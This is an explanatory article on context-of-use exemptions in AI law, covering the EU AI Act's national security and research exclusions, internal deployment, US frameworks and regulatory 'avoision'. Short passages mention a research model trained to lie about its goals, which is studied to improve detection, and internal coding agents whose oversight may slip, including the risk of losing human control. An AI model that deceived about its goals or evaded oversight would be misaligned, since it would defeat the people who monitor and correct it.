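# Context-of-Use Exemptions in AI Safety Regulation: National Security, Law Enforcement, Research and Internal Deployment

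## What these exemptions are and the rules they sit in

Many rules on artificial intelligence (AI) depend on where and for what purpose someone uses a system, so one model can fall under different rules in different settings. Suppose a company in the European Union trains a large language model, tries it out in its own offices, and later supplies it for a public chatbot and to a police force, an intelligence service and a university laboratory. The main law in all five settings is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026.

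The Act applies in full to the chatbot. The company has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Since 2 August 2026, users must also be told that they are dealing with a machine, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Police use of the model to judge the reliability of evidence falls in an area that the Act lists as high-risk. High-risk systems are subject to duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight, but these do not start until December 2027.

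The Act does not apply when an intelligence service runs the same analysis on the same model exclusively for national security. This is true even if the company built the product for civilians, according to Recital 24, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble (reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX).

Article 2 of the AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts AI systems and models if their only purpose, both when they are built and when they are used, is "scientific research and development". A version that the laboratory builds for that purpose should qualify, but a subscription to the public chatbot probably does not, because the company developed the chatbot to sell it.

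The Act does not apply to a developer's internal research, testing or development before release. But California requires a large developer to give the state, normally every three months, summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, notes in its comparison of these laws.

A context-of-use exemption lifts some or all duties based on who uses an AI system, where, or for what purpose, regardless of the system's capability. The model in the example has the same weights at the police station and at the intelligence service, and it can do the same harm in both. Legislators had reasons for treating the two uses differently, but critics regard some of the resulting provisions as loopholes. Much of that dispute is about exact wording, mostly in the AI Act.

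### The AI Act in outline

The Act regulates AI systems and, separately, the general-purpose models inside many of them. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. For example, a chatbot is an AI system, and the language model that generates its text is a GPAI model. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language, or images or video from text. The test can misclassify models in either direction.

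Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or model (or has someone else develop it) and brings it to market under its own name. Lighter duties fall on the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. In the example, the company is a provider and the police force is a deployer. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns, in a summary of draft Commission guidelines, that a business which fine-tunes a general-purpose model for a listed high-risk use may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties that come with that role.

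A product comes under the Act when it is placed on the market or put into service, terms defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or a GPAI model available on the EU market, for payment or free of charge. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use in the EU, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use. A company can therefore put into service an AI system it built purely for itself. "Putting into service" doesn't cover GPAI models, so a company that never offers its model to anyone may never become its "provider". However, the Commission considers that a model also counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This interpretation guides the Commission's enforcement, but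 only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Act sorts AI systems into tiers. The top tier covers prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and live biometric identification by police in public spaces. Some of these bans apply only in certain contexts; the ban on emotion recognition, for example, covers only workplaces and schools. The next tier covers high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety part of a product, under certain EU product laws (Annex I of the Act), or if its intended use is on a list (Annex III) that includes hiring, exam scoring and credit. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject only to disclosure rules, and the rest are subject to almost no rules.

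GPAI models have their own tiers of obligations. Every provider must complete the paperwork described above, though open-source releases are exempt from some of it. The Act classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their providers must also run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

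Much of this apparatus comes from EU product safety law, which governs toys, lifts and medical devices. A provider of a high-risk system goes through a conformity assessment, sometimes with an outside inspector called a notified body, to show that the system meets the requirements. The provider then affixes the CE mark, which also appears on plugs and kettles. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending regulation of July 2026, describes the high-risk requirements as complementing product law by addressing problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

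The AI Act's origins in product law explain much about its exemptions. Product law applies from the point of sale, because a prototype endangers few people outside the workshop, and it judges a product by the use its maker intends. The AI Act keeps both assumptions. They fit a kettle better than a language model, which has no single intended use and which its developer can use for serious work long before selling it.

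### What a rule can attach to

The example involves four triggers: what the model can do, what the system is for, who uses it, and whether it has reached the market.

The Act's systemic-risk duties depend on how capable a model is. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, the Act presumes a model is capable enough if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

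High-risk status under Annex III depends on a system's intended use. Under the Act, the intended purpose is determined by the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation, which gives providers some say in their own classification. The draft guidelines would limit that say. According to Paul, Weiss, a blanket clause in the terms of service forbidding high-risk uses would not be enough if the product's documentation or marketing makes such uses feasible and foreseeable. The provider would have to exclude them "clearly, concretely and coherently" across all its materials.

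Some of the Act's rules depend on who is using the AI. The Act defines a law enforcement authority by its public powers, and it exempts private individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of deployers. The national security exclusion depends instead on the purpose of the use and applies "regardless of the type of entity". A private contractor can therefore benefit from it, while an intelligence agency that also uses the system for another purpose may not. National security can also be hard to separate from law enforcement, which the Act defines to include preventing threats to public security. A post on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog points to the practical difficulty of telling public security from national security.

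Market entry is the trigger inherited from product law, but a single rule often needs several triggers at once. The ban on live biometric identification applies only when a particular technique is used for law enforcement in a publicly accessible place. Even when the ban does not apply, the high-risk duties still might.

Of the four, only capability is a property of the model itself. The purpose, the user and the market status can all change quickly without any change to the weights.

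### Kinds of exemption

People use "exemption" for several legal devices with quite different effects.

An exclusion from scope means that none of a law's duties apply to the excluded activity. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes national security and scientific research in this way. It contains no procedure for claiming the exclusion, so a user who relies on it files nothing. Other laws, such as data protection law, may still apply.

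An exception to a ban is narrower because it permits a practice that the law otherwise forbids, while the rest of the law still applies. For example, the recent amending regulation adds a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, but its Recital 13 preserves lawful generation by the authorities for criminal investigations. It also preserves red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) that checks whether a system complies with the ban.

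A waiver, unlike an exclusion from scope, requires the provider to make its case to a regulator, who decides on that particular case. For example, a provider whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the systemic-risk duties stop applying once the provider learns of the decision. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

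The filter in Article 6(3) is something between an exclusion and a waiver. A provider can conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider needs no approval, but it must document its conclusion and register the system in an EU database.

Rules also exclude many developers through thresholds of size or computation. California's main duties, for instance, apply only to companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds are not context-of-use exemptions, because they don't depend on where or why anyone uses the model.

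### What applies now

As of December 2026, the Act's rules for GPAI models are in force and enforceable, but its main duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The dates below come from the amending regulation and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new GPAI models |
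| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the GPAI duties; disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |
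| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrections. Fines for GPAI providers run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

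The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their national authorities. The police force in the example must already comply with the prohibitions, but for now the delay matters more to it than any exemption, because no high-risk duties apply until December 2027. If the force's system reached the market before then and its design does not change significantly, the deadline is August 2030.

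### American instruments and company frameworks

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act. Its rules and their exemptions are spread across instruments with very different legal force.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies but reaches companies only through powers the agencies already hold or through the companies' consent, and a later president can revoke it. The order of 2 June 2026 relies on consent. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes its framework for frontier models (the most capable ones) as voluntary. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release. Another order,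 on "super intelligence", followed on 29 September alongside an accord with industry. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

A national security memorandum is a presidential directive to the defence and intelligence agencies, and parts of it may be secret. The June 2026 memorandum calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Civilian agencies get their detailed instructions on buying and using AI from memoranda issued by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. Those memoranda generally do not cover national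 security systems, the statutory category for intelligence, military and related information systems.

State statutes are the rules that bind AI companies directly. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, but Illinois's requirements for safety frameworks and yearly independent audits don't apply until 2028. All three use the same computation and revenue thresholds. METR treats them as very similar laws that differ mainly in their incident-reporting deadlines, the detail of the frameworks, and the Illinois audits.

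A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A typical commitment is not to release a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon until certain protections are in place. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act also calls for a framework. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, share their frameworks with the AI Office and publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Both regimes prescribe topics that a framework must cover, but the company writes the commitments. If a company promises a safeguard only for models it releases to the public, a regulator cannot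 use that promise to require the safeguard for models used only inside the company.

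## When an exemption becomes a structural loophole

A safeguard that a company promises only for its released models may be a sensible limit, or it may miss the danger that made people want the safeguard. Exemptions in law raise the same doubt. A structural loophole is an exemption that, by its design and without anyone breaking the law, leaves uncovered the risk that legislators wrote the rule to address. The argument that a particular exemption fits this description has four premises:

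1. The risk that the rule addresses comes from what the system can do.
2. The exemption depends on where, by whom or for what purpose someone uses the system.
3. The capability can move to another context cheaply.
4. No duty applies at the crossing (the passage of a model, a variant of it, or its output from one context to another), or none that outsiders can check.

If all four are true, the exemption leaves the targeted risk uncovered. Each is open to a serious objection.

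### Objections to the premises

Many people reject premise 1. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports a common argument that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. On this view, harm comes from use, so exempting a harmless use leaves no gap. The study replies that developers are better placed than their customers to judge what a model can do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that if AI agents commit 10,000 frauds in a day, a use-based regime has the police respond to each one, while the developer whose model made them possible might face no consequences.

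Both sides are right, but about different rules. A hiring tool endangers applicants because an employer relies on it, and a crude model can harm them just as a capable one can. Premise 1 therefore fails for much of the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but it holds for the Act's systemic-risk duties, which depend on capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar approach to thresholds, which can depend on a model's cost, test results or number of commercial users, among other things. The report recommends starting from the rule's purpose.

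The best reply to premise 2 is that context is part of the risk, so a law that considers context also considers risk. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is less dangerous on a locked network with ten vetted users than on a public website. This reply is correct for many laboratories, but context can also raise the risk. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that AI companies often do their own research with "helpful-only" models, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Companies may also let internal systems write code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. In such cases in-house use is more dangerous, and an exemption that assumes it is safer is mistaken.

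Whether Premise 3 holds depends on what has to be moved. A model's weights are easy to copy, but the copy may be useless without the sensors, data or staff that the original relied on. Language models are easier to move than most software because one set of weights serves many purposes.

As for premise 4, a duty often does apply when a system moves from an exempt use to a covered one. A research model comes under the AI Act when its developer places it on the market. Under Recital 24, a military or intelligence system also comes under the Act if someone uses it for policing or another civilian purpose. It's harder to say whether outsiders can check. Kwon and Casper note that a system kept in-house gets none of the user reports or attention from researchers, journalists and competitors that a product on sale attracts.

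Still, a company that ignores a duty nobody checks is breaking the law, which is evasion rather than a structural loophole. The gap is structural only if a company can obey the law and still leave the risk uncovered. Kwon and Casper describe how this could happen. A company assesses an internal system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects new tools to it throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable. But if each change is immaterial under the company's own criteria, the changes trigger no new disclosure, and the next quarterly report contains only a summary.

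### Three different failures

People use the word "loophole" for three failures that call for different remedies. An exempt system can cause harm within the exempt context, it can spread beyond that context, or someone can relabel a use to qualify for the exemption.

Harm inside the exempt context involves no crossing. Suppose an intelligence service relies on a poorly tested model to judge evidence and puts the wrong person under surveillance. The harm occurs where the AI Act never applied, so premises 3 and 4 are irrelevant. The remedy is better oversight of the service by courts, a parliamentary committee or its own ministry.

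The four premises describe leakage, as when thieves copy the weights of a laboratory's model or a contractor reuses a military model in a civilian product. Good oversight of the laboratory's experiments won't necessarily prevent this, but security requirements and duties that apply when a model leaves the exempt context might.

Relabelling changes how a company describes its use of a capability, but not where the capability is used. For example, a company might try out a product on paying customers, which the rule covers, and call it research. Clearer definitions help, as does a regulator willing to check what the company is actually doing.

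An exemption can have all of these problems at once, but each needs its own evidence. For example, the theft of a model is not evidence that companies disguise products as research.

### Avoision

Legal scholars use the term "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, which obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Relabelling often takes this form. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways companies might practise avoision under the AI Act. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17 percent to development costs. Fines under the Act run up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. Companies therefore have a financial motive to avoid the Act's requirements without breaking them.

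The catalogue has three tiers, according to how much of the Act the company escapes:

- **Scope.** The company arranges its technology so that the Act doesn't apply at all. It might, for instance, put a human reviewer on top of an AI system and argue that the combination is no longer an autonomous, machine-based system.
- **Exemptions.** The company fits its work into a carve-out, such as those for scientific research and open-source software. It might release a model under an open licence knowing that few others can afford to run it.
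- **Categories.** The company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a lighter class of duties. It might present a tool for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, because education is on the high-risk list.

Yew and colleagues include a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs contrary to the Act's intent in some way, and makes economic sense for the company, for example by lowering its compliance costs. The intent criterion is the hardest to apply because the Act has two stated aims, promoting innovation and protecting people. A company that moves staff from compliance to research may be promoting innovation at the expense of protecting people.

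The catalogue is mostly predictions. The paper appeared in June 2025, before most of the AI Act's duties had started, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was "little documentation" of avoision under the Act at the time. They add that courts had yet to interpret the Act and might rule out some of the strategies. The catalogue also leaves out national security, so it provides no evidence of how companies or agencies would use that exclusion.

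### Whales, seeds and vans

Yew and colleagues offer a historical example for each tier to make up for the lack of cases. Later events complicate the lesson of these examples.

Yew and colleagues use whaling as their example for the exemptions tier. A 1946 convention lets governments license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Whaling under a valid licence is exempt from the convention's other rules, including a later moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan began issuing such licences for the Antarctic in the late 1980s. Yew and colleagues cite a figure of about 330 whales a year.

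Australia sued Japan over the programme, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the licences for its second phase fell outside the exemption. Whether a state's whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", according to the summary of the judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The judges asked whether the programme's design and scale were reasonable given its stated aims. Japan had set a target of about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double the earlier number, and the court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods would be enough. The judges declined to define scientific research, and they did not treat sales of whale meat or officials' mixed motives as decisive. The ruling came more than eight years after the second phase began.

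The example for the scope tier is crops bred by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which change the genes at random, and keeping the useful mutants. In *Perverse Innovation*, Burk (2015) argues that seed companies turned to these methods to escape the EU's strict rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), even though random changes might pose more risk than targeted ones. Burk adds that growers have had to withdraw some mutant varieties because of raised levels of natural toxins.

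EU law, by contrast, counts these crops as GMOs but expressly exempts those bred by older methods, which have a long safety record, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018). The court refused to extend the exemption to newer methods because their risks might resemble those of inserting foreign DNA, and exempting them would have compromised the aim of the law. So seed companies that used the older methods were relying on an exemption that legislators had written for those methods. The EU has since begun what resembles a move from regulating by context to regulating by capability. Rules that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 classify plants from newer techniques by their genetic make-up instead of by how breeders produced them, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

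Chrysler's PT Cruiser, the example for the categories tier, best fits the idea of avoision. It was equipped like a car but counted as a light truck under American fuel-economy rules because its rear seats could be removed to leave a flat floor. In a 2002 news story quoted by The Autopian, a company spokesman called those rules the "primary advantage" of truck status.

Yew and colleagues also write that Chrysler imported the vehicle as a passenger car and then tore out the seats to avoid a tax, but the documented case of that scheme involves Ford. Ford shipped Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats, paid the 2.5 percent duty on passenger vehicles instead of the 25 percent duty on cargo vans, and removed the seats before the vans left the port. A trade court accepted this as tariff engineering, the lawful practice of designing a product to qualify for a lower duty. The Federal Circuit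 reversed that decision in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), where it considered what Ford intended the vans for and called the seats a "sham". Ford later paid $365 million to settle the government's claims, with no finding of liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M*. Genuine tariff engineering remained legal, according to the customs-law post *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019).

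Conduct that is treated as avoision for years can therefore turn out to be a breach. In the whaling and Ford cases, judges compared the label with physical facts, such as the number of whales killed and the missing headrests. A regulator who suspects that a company has relabelled a commercial AI project as research would have to look for similar facts inside the company.

### Why legislators exempt

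The simplest reason for an exemption is that the legislature has no power over the activity. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Act could not have fully covered it, whatever lawmakers thought of the risk. American states likewise have little power over federal agencies. This lack of power fully explains why a particular law doesn't cover an activity, but not why the bodies that do have the power should leave it unregulated too.

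Secrecy is another reason. Providers of high-risk systems have to document how their systems work and where they fail. An army that gave such documents to a civilian regulator would risk informing its enemies. Companies make a milder version of this argument about trade secrets, and Kwon and Casper accept this concern as legitimate. They also point out that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and that other industries let regulators verify compliance under confidentiality rules. The need for secrecy is therefore a better reason to keep oversight confidential than to remove it.

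The argument from freedom of science is harder to answer. Recital 25 of the AI Act states that the Act should respect that freedom and not undermine research and development. If scientists needed approval for each experimental system, officials would gain a say in which questions they could study. Safety research would suffer in particular, because it often involves building a system that misbehaves, which a rule that every system must behave well would forbid.

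Defenders of exemptions also point out that other law still applies. For example, data protection law can cover a research project, and the laws of war bind an army. The Court of Justice of the European Union similarly noted that growers could not release the exempt crops as they liked and that member states could still regulate them. This defence works only if the other law addresses the same risk, and data protection law does little about a model that could help someone make a weapon.

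Finally, most prototypes never hurt anyone, and regulating their tests could make it harder for developers to find faults. If companies had to pay the full cost of compliance at the first experiment instead of at the sale, small ones would probably test less. Kwon and Casper see a trade-off in where to draw the boundary between research and deployment. An exemption that is too narrow burdens legitimate research and may discourage useful experiments, while a broad one is easy to exploit.

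### When the gap is deliberate

Legislators deliberately excluded national security from the AI Act. The exclusion can still be a loophole under the definition used here, which concerns what an exemption leaves uncovered, whether or not the gap was intended. Some would reserve the term for oversights, and that objection has force against critics who treat every exemption as a drafting error.

The crop example shows why the reason for the choice matters more than the fact that someone made it. European legislators exempted the older breeding methods because they judged them safe. If they were right, the exemption left little risk uncovered and was not a loophole. A legislature that exempts an activity because it lacks the power to regulate it has not judged the activity safe, and the risk may be as large as before. Calling that exemption a structural loophole means that the risk remains, though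 someone may reasonably argue that the exemption is still justified.

Some gaps may be useful. Burk compares them to patent law, under which competitors are expected to "invent around" a patent but are penalised for trivial substitutes. Regulators could similarly design loopholes so that avoiding a rule requires real innovation. Yew and colleagues also accept that exploitable loopholes sometimes produce socially beneficial inventions.

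The remedy does depend on whether legislators chose the exemption deliberately. A court can refuse to stretch an exemption, as the European judges did with the newer breeding methods, but only the legislature should delete one that legislators plainly chose. The scope of that choice also matters, because legislators who deliberately exempted prototypes may never have considered unreleased systems in daily use. Kwon and Casper, who also trace the gaps around internal use to product law, argue that policymakers should decide explicitly whether to exempt such systems.

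### Three hard cases

Missile guidance software that a contractor writes for one army and sells to nobody else is a poor example of a structural loophole, even though it can kill and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Act's duties are not meant to control lethal force, which Recital 24 leaves to international law, so the exclusion does not leave a risk that the Act targets unregulated. The software is also hard to reuse elsewhere, because it is tuned to one missile's sensors and fins and has few civilian uses. A strike on the wrong building would be harm inside the exempt context, and preventing it is a matter for the laws of war and the army's own testing. This conclusion would be different if the contractor had built the software on a general-purpose vision model that could easily be adapted for the police.

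In the second case, a university team trains a small language model to lie about its goals, to study how to detect the lying. Researchers call this a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice, and Kwon and Casper give it as an example of what the Act's research exemption is for. Anyone with access could copy the model in minutes, so premise 3 holds. But a small model can do little, so a stolen copy would be a nuisance at worst, and premise 1 fails. The same training applied to one of the most capable models would produce a powerful system with a known tendency to deceive, and its theft would matter a great deal. As worded, the research exemption has no limit on capability, so it could cover both models.

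The internal coding agent comes closest to a structural loophole. A company gives its best model access to the company's code, lets it run experiments and uses it to help build the next model. Premise 1 holds because California's law targets the loss of human control over a frontier model, among other risks, and that risk grows with capability. Premise 2 is only partly true. Kwon and Casper argue that in the EU, speeding up commercial development should not count as scientific research, and that an agent in daily use has probably been "put into service". California requires public transparency reports only when a model is released outside the company. It also collects summaries of internal risk, but these are confidential.

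Premise 3 holds easily because the agent's code goes into products and its research helps build the next model, which is why Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment. When the company releases the next model, the release duties apply to that model but not to the agent that helped build it.

That leaves premise 4. California receives summaries without the underlying test data and, according to Kwon and Casper, has no independent means of verifying them. Lying in a summary is illegal, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers. The structural gap is therefore narrower than a complete exemption. It arises when an honest company's own criteria miss a danger and outsiders lack the data to notice it.

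## The national security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes no duties on an intelligence service that uses AI exclusively for national security, even if a private company built and operates the system. The service does not even have to file a confidential summary of the risks. National law and human rights law still bind it, and data protection law sometimes does. The exclusion's effect therefore depends on its scope and on how strict those other laws are.

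The European Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council, which represents member state governments, added national security later that year. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and seven other groups opposed the addition in *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*. They wanted any national security exemption to pass a test of strict necessity and proportionality, but the final Act contains no such test.

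### Article 2(3), clause by clause

*Article 2 Scope* reproduces the amended text, in which the exclusion has three parts. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law, and it does not "in any event" affect the member states' competences (their legal powers) in national security. This holds whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work, so a government can hire a contractor to run a watchlist without bringing the matter under EU authority.

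The main exclusion is in the middle part, which covers AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The two phrases lead to different results for a system with several uses. A product sold for both espionage and policing fails the "exclusively" test, but "in so far" divides a system by its uses, so that one use can fall outside the Act while another falls inside. The July 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

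The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" appears here too, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that it covers private operators working for the state. The exclusion does not cover Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, because the Commission treats their activities as falling under the Act.

The last part of Article 2(3) exempts foreign systems whose output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act normally applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. Without the exemption, it would cover an American company that analyses satellite pictures on servers in Virginia and sends its findings to a European defence ministry. If the ministry forwarded the findings to the police for a criminal case,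 the company could become subject to the Act even though it had no part in that decision.

None of the three parts defines "military", "defence" or "national security". ECNL asked whether facial recognition by soldiers on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would count as a military purpose. Recital 24 of the final text lists humanitarian purposes among those that the Act covers, so the Act would apparently apply if an army used a battlefield recognition system to identify earthquake victims. The text does not settle whether peacekeeping is a military purpose.

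### Systems with two purposes

Recital 24 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*) explains how the exclusion applies when a system has more than one purpose or changes purpose. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding as its articles are. Read together, Recital 24 and the Commission's guidelines lead to the following results.

| Supplied for | Used for | Does the Act cover the use? | Who must ensure compliance? |
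|---|---|---|---|
| National security only | National security | No | Nobody |
| National security only | Policing or civilian work, even temporarily | Yes | Whoever uses it for the new purpose |
| National security and policing | Policing | Yes | The provider, plus the police as deployer |
| National security and policing | National security | No | The provider still must, because it also supplies the police |
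| Civilian work or policing | National security | No | The provider, for the product it sold |

The case in the second row is the most demanding. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the new user has to check that the system complies before using it. But much of what the Act requires of a high-risk system, such as technical documentation and record-keeping, is easiest to provide during development. A police force that borrows an intelligence tool may have none of this, and the original developer had no duty to produce it. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, ask what guarantees that anyone will bring a repurposed military system into compliance, and what happens if nobody does.

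The binding articles offer some support for the recital's answer. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. This rule applies only if someone has already placed the system on the market or put it into service, and supplying it to an intelligence service arguably meets that condition. However, the recital does not mention Article 25, and the Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on that article.

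Companies that sell to both civilian and national security customers have less to gain from the exclusion than its breadth suggests. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects them to need two products, one that complies with the Act and one that does not, and doubts that building a separate system just to escape the Act would pay. A company could instead sell one compliant product to everybody, since nothing in Recital 24 prevents an intelligence service from buying it. The economics would be different for a specialist contractor with no civilian customers.

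### A model sold only to a defence ministry

The second subparagraph of Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" and does not mention models. Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells it only to one defence ministry. The applications the ministry builds for defence are AI systems and fall outside the Act, but it is less clear whether the company is exempt from the duties of a provider of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

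The wording of Article 2 suggests that the national security exclusion does not cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The article refers to "AI systems or AI models" where it excludes scientific research and development before release, and its opening paragraph lists providers of GPAI models separately from providers of systems. A court could infer that legislators left models out of the national security clause on purpose. A model sold to a single customer would still be general-purpose, and the sale can still count as placing it on the market.

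The ministry's best answer is the opening part of Article 2(3), which is not limited to systems. If the company had to publish a summary of the training data, or the AI Office could demand documents about a classified model, the ministry could say that the EU was interfering in national defence. The literal reading would also, oddly, exempt the software that plans a military operation but regulate the language model inside it.

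It is unsettled whether the national security exclusion covers AI models as well as AI systems. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page exempts "AI systems" designed exclusively for national security purposes and lists model providers separately among those with duties, so it repeats the ambiguity. The national security passages in the Commission's guidelines do not discuss models. The Act's text favours applying its duties to model providers, though a government would have a serious argument against enforcement.

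The answer probably affects few models at present. A company that sells the same model to the public is a GPAI provider anyway. A ministry that trains a model for its own use and supplies it to no one else has not placed it on the market, so it does not need the exclusion.

### The conflict with La Quadrature du Net

In October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on French, Belgian and British measures that made telecoms companies retain or hand over data on their customers' communications and locations. According to the court's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), EU law forbids states from requiring general and indiscriminate retention or transfer of this data, whether to fight crime or to safeguard national security. The court made an exception for states facing a serious threat to their national security.

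In La Quadrature du Net, the judgment in the French and Belgian cases, the court rejected the argument that a national security purpose is enough to take a measure outside EU law. According to Vogiatzoglou, the court confined the exception to purely governmental activity. EU law applies when a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. By contrast, Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes national security work regardless of who carries it out. Vogiatzoglou concludes that the provision arguably contradicts case law that ranks above the Act. Member states had responded to the same judgment in 2021 by trying to add a nearly identical clause to a proposed ePrivacy Regulation.

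The states' reply rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 relies on the same article and adds that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules. The argument is also practical, since security agencies may, as Vogiatzoglou notes, lack the money and skills to build AI without industry. If buying from a company triggered EU law, the treaty would protect only the few services able to write all their own software.

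Constantino and van der Linden offer Dutch law as an example of such national rules. A 2017 act lets the Dutch intelligence service use data and algorithmic tools only to protect national security and the democratic legal order. It also requires the data to be accurate and complete and the models to be trustworthy. These requirements resemble the AI Act's rules on human oversight and accuracy, so applying the AI Act there might change little. Constantino and van der Linden are less confident about states whose intelligence services have a record of questionable practices.

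The conflict with the court may be smaller than it looks. In La Quadrature du Net, the judges interpreted an existing directive on privacy in electronic communications, which regulates telecoms companies directly, and held that it covered what those companies did on a state's orders. It doesn't follow that every later EU law has to cover private contractors. Constantino and van der Linden conclude only that the treaty did not require the AI Act to exempt national security. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) criticise the exclusion in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, but they too leave open whether rulings about telecoms data extend to AI.

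On this view, legislators could have regulated the contractor but were free not to. The court could still narrow the exclusion without striking any of it down, by interpreting "exclusively" and "national security" strictly, as it already does with exceptions on security grounds.

### National security and public security

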